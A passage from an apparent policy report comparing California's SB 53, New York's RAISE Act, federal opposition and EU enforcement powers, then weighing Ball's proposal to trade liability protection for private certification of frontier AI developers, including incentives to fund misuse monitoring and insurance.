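California's governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. California Legislature analysts note that those summaries stay confidential, so the law requires a form of layered disclosure.

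California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a company redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so a regulator can later check whether its stated reasons were honest. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements can also bring civil liability.

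The duty to report incidents is narrow. When a customer misuses a model, the harm counts as a critical incident only if a catastrophic risk has come about, meaning that a single incident has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion of damage. Thefts of a model's weights count only if they lead to death or injury. The hypothetical steward could know about all 100 misuse sessions and legally report none of them. If it hosts a model that somebody else trained, the act may not cover it.

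The legislature's analysts list several amendments that weakened the bill. One cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single level 2 audit to cost. Another removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which is unfortunate because a contractor's staff were well placed to notice the outsiders using Mythos Preview.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version gives companies less time to report an incident than California's law does, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

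Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considers burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must comply unless Congress or a court removes these duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules, but a company preparing for New York's January start should check for newer legislation.

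The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require corrections and fine foreign companies that supply the European market, as OpenMined explains. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers cover developers of open-weight models too. Under the European code, a developer could also have to report an attack that shuts down a hospital, even if the harm is far below California's threshold, provided the developer learns that its model was involved.

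### Certification, insurance and protection from liability

An authority must prove a breach before it can fine a steward, which may take years. Losing certification can hurt the steward sooner if customers or regulators require it. A network could write into its contracts that a steward loses certification after missing two repair deadlines, and that members may then leave without penalty. Members who need the model may prefer to ignore missed deadlines, so someone who doesn't use the model should decide whether to revoke certification.

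Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using legal protection to encourage AI developers to become certified. A government commission would license several private regulators, and developers could choose to join one. The regulator would publish safety standards and audit its members every year. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and the regulator could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards.

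Ball argues that AI is like electricity or the telephone network, and that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. Lawsuits would also leave the first standards to be written by judges and juries who lack technical expertise, and legal and administrative costs take about half of the compensation that American courts award in such cases. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, who may not be the party most at fault.

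Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To deter this, the commission could revoke a regulator's licence, which would strip protection from every developer it had certified. That gives each developer a reason to avoid regulators that certify careless companies, but officials may hesitate to impose a penalty this broad. If two regulators each certified three of the six companies in the White House accord, revoking one licence would remove protection from half of them at once, including any that had followed the rules.

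The main objection is that the protection weakens the steward's incentive to prevent misuse. Suppose misuse of the steward's model costs victims $30 million a year, and a better monitor for $4 million would prevent half of it. If victims recover 40% of their losses in court, the monitor saves the steward $6 million, which is more than its price. With full protection it saves the steward nothing, and the steward will buy it only if the private regulator requires it.

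Ball would answer that the regulator should require the monitor, and he has a point where lawsuits work badly. If victims can trace only one attack in ten to the model and recover their losses in those cases, the monitor saves the steward just $1.5 million, so liability alone would not lead the steward to buy it either. The proposal therefore depends on how demanding the private standards are and how quickly they change, because a certified developer has little financial reason to exceed them.

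Two weaker versions would preserve more of the incentive. Protection could apply only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. The second version seems better because a developer that ignored a cheap and obvious safeguard could still lose in court. However, Ball expects that some companies would then decline to join.

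Insurance works in the opposite way, because an insurer that pays for misuse has a reason to inspect the steward and can raise the premium when reviewers start dismissing real flags. But insurers need past claims to estimate losses, and there are few for AI misuse. Ball recalls that in the 1980s unpredictable American verdicts left vaccine makers and day-care providers struggling to get any cover. His full protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would also leave companies little reason to buy this insurance. A legislature that wants insurers to police stewards should therefore leave at least part of the liability in place.
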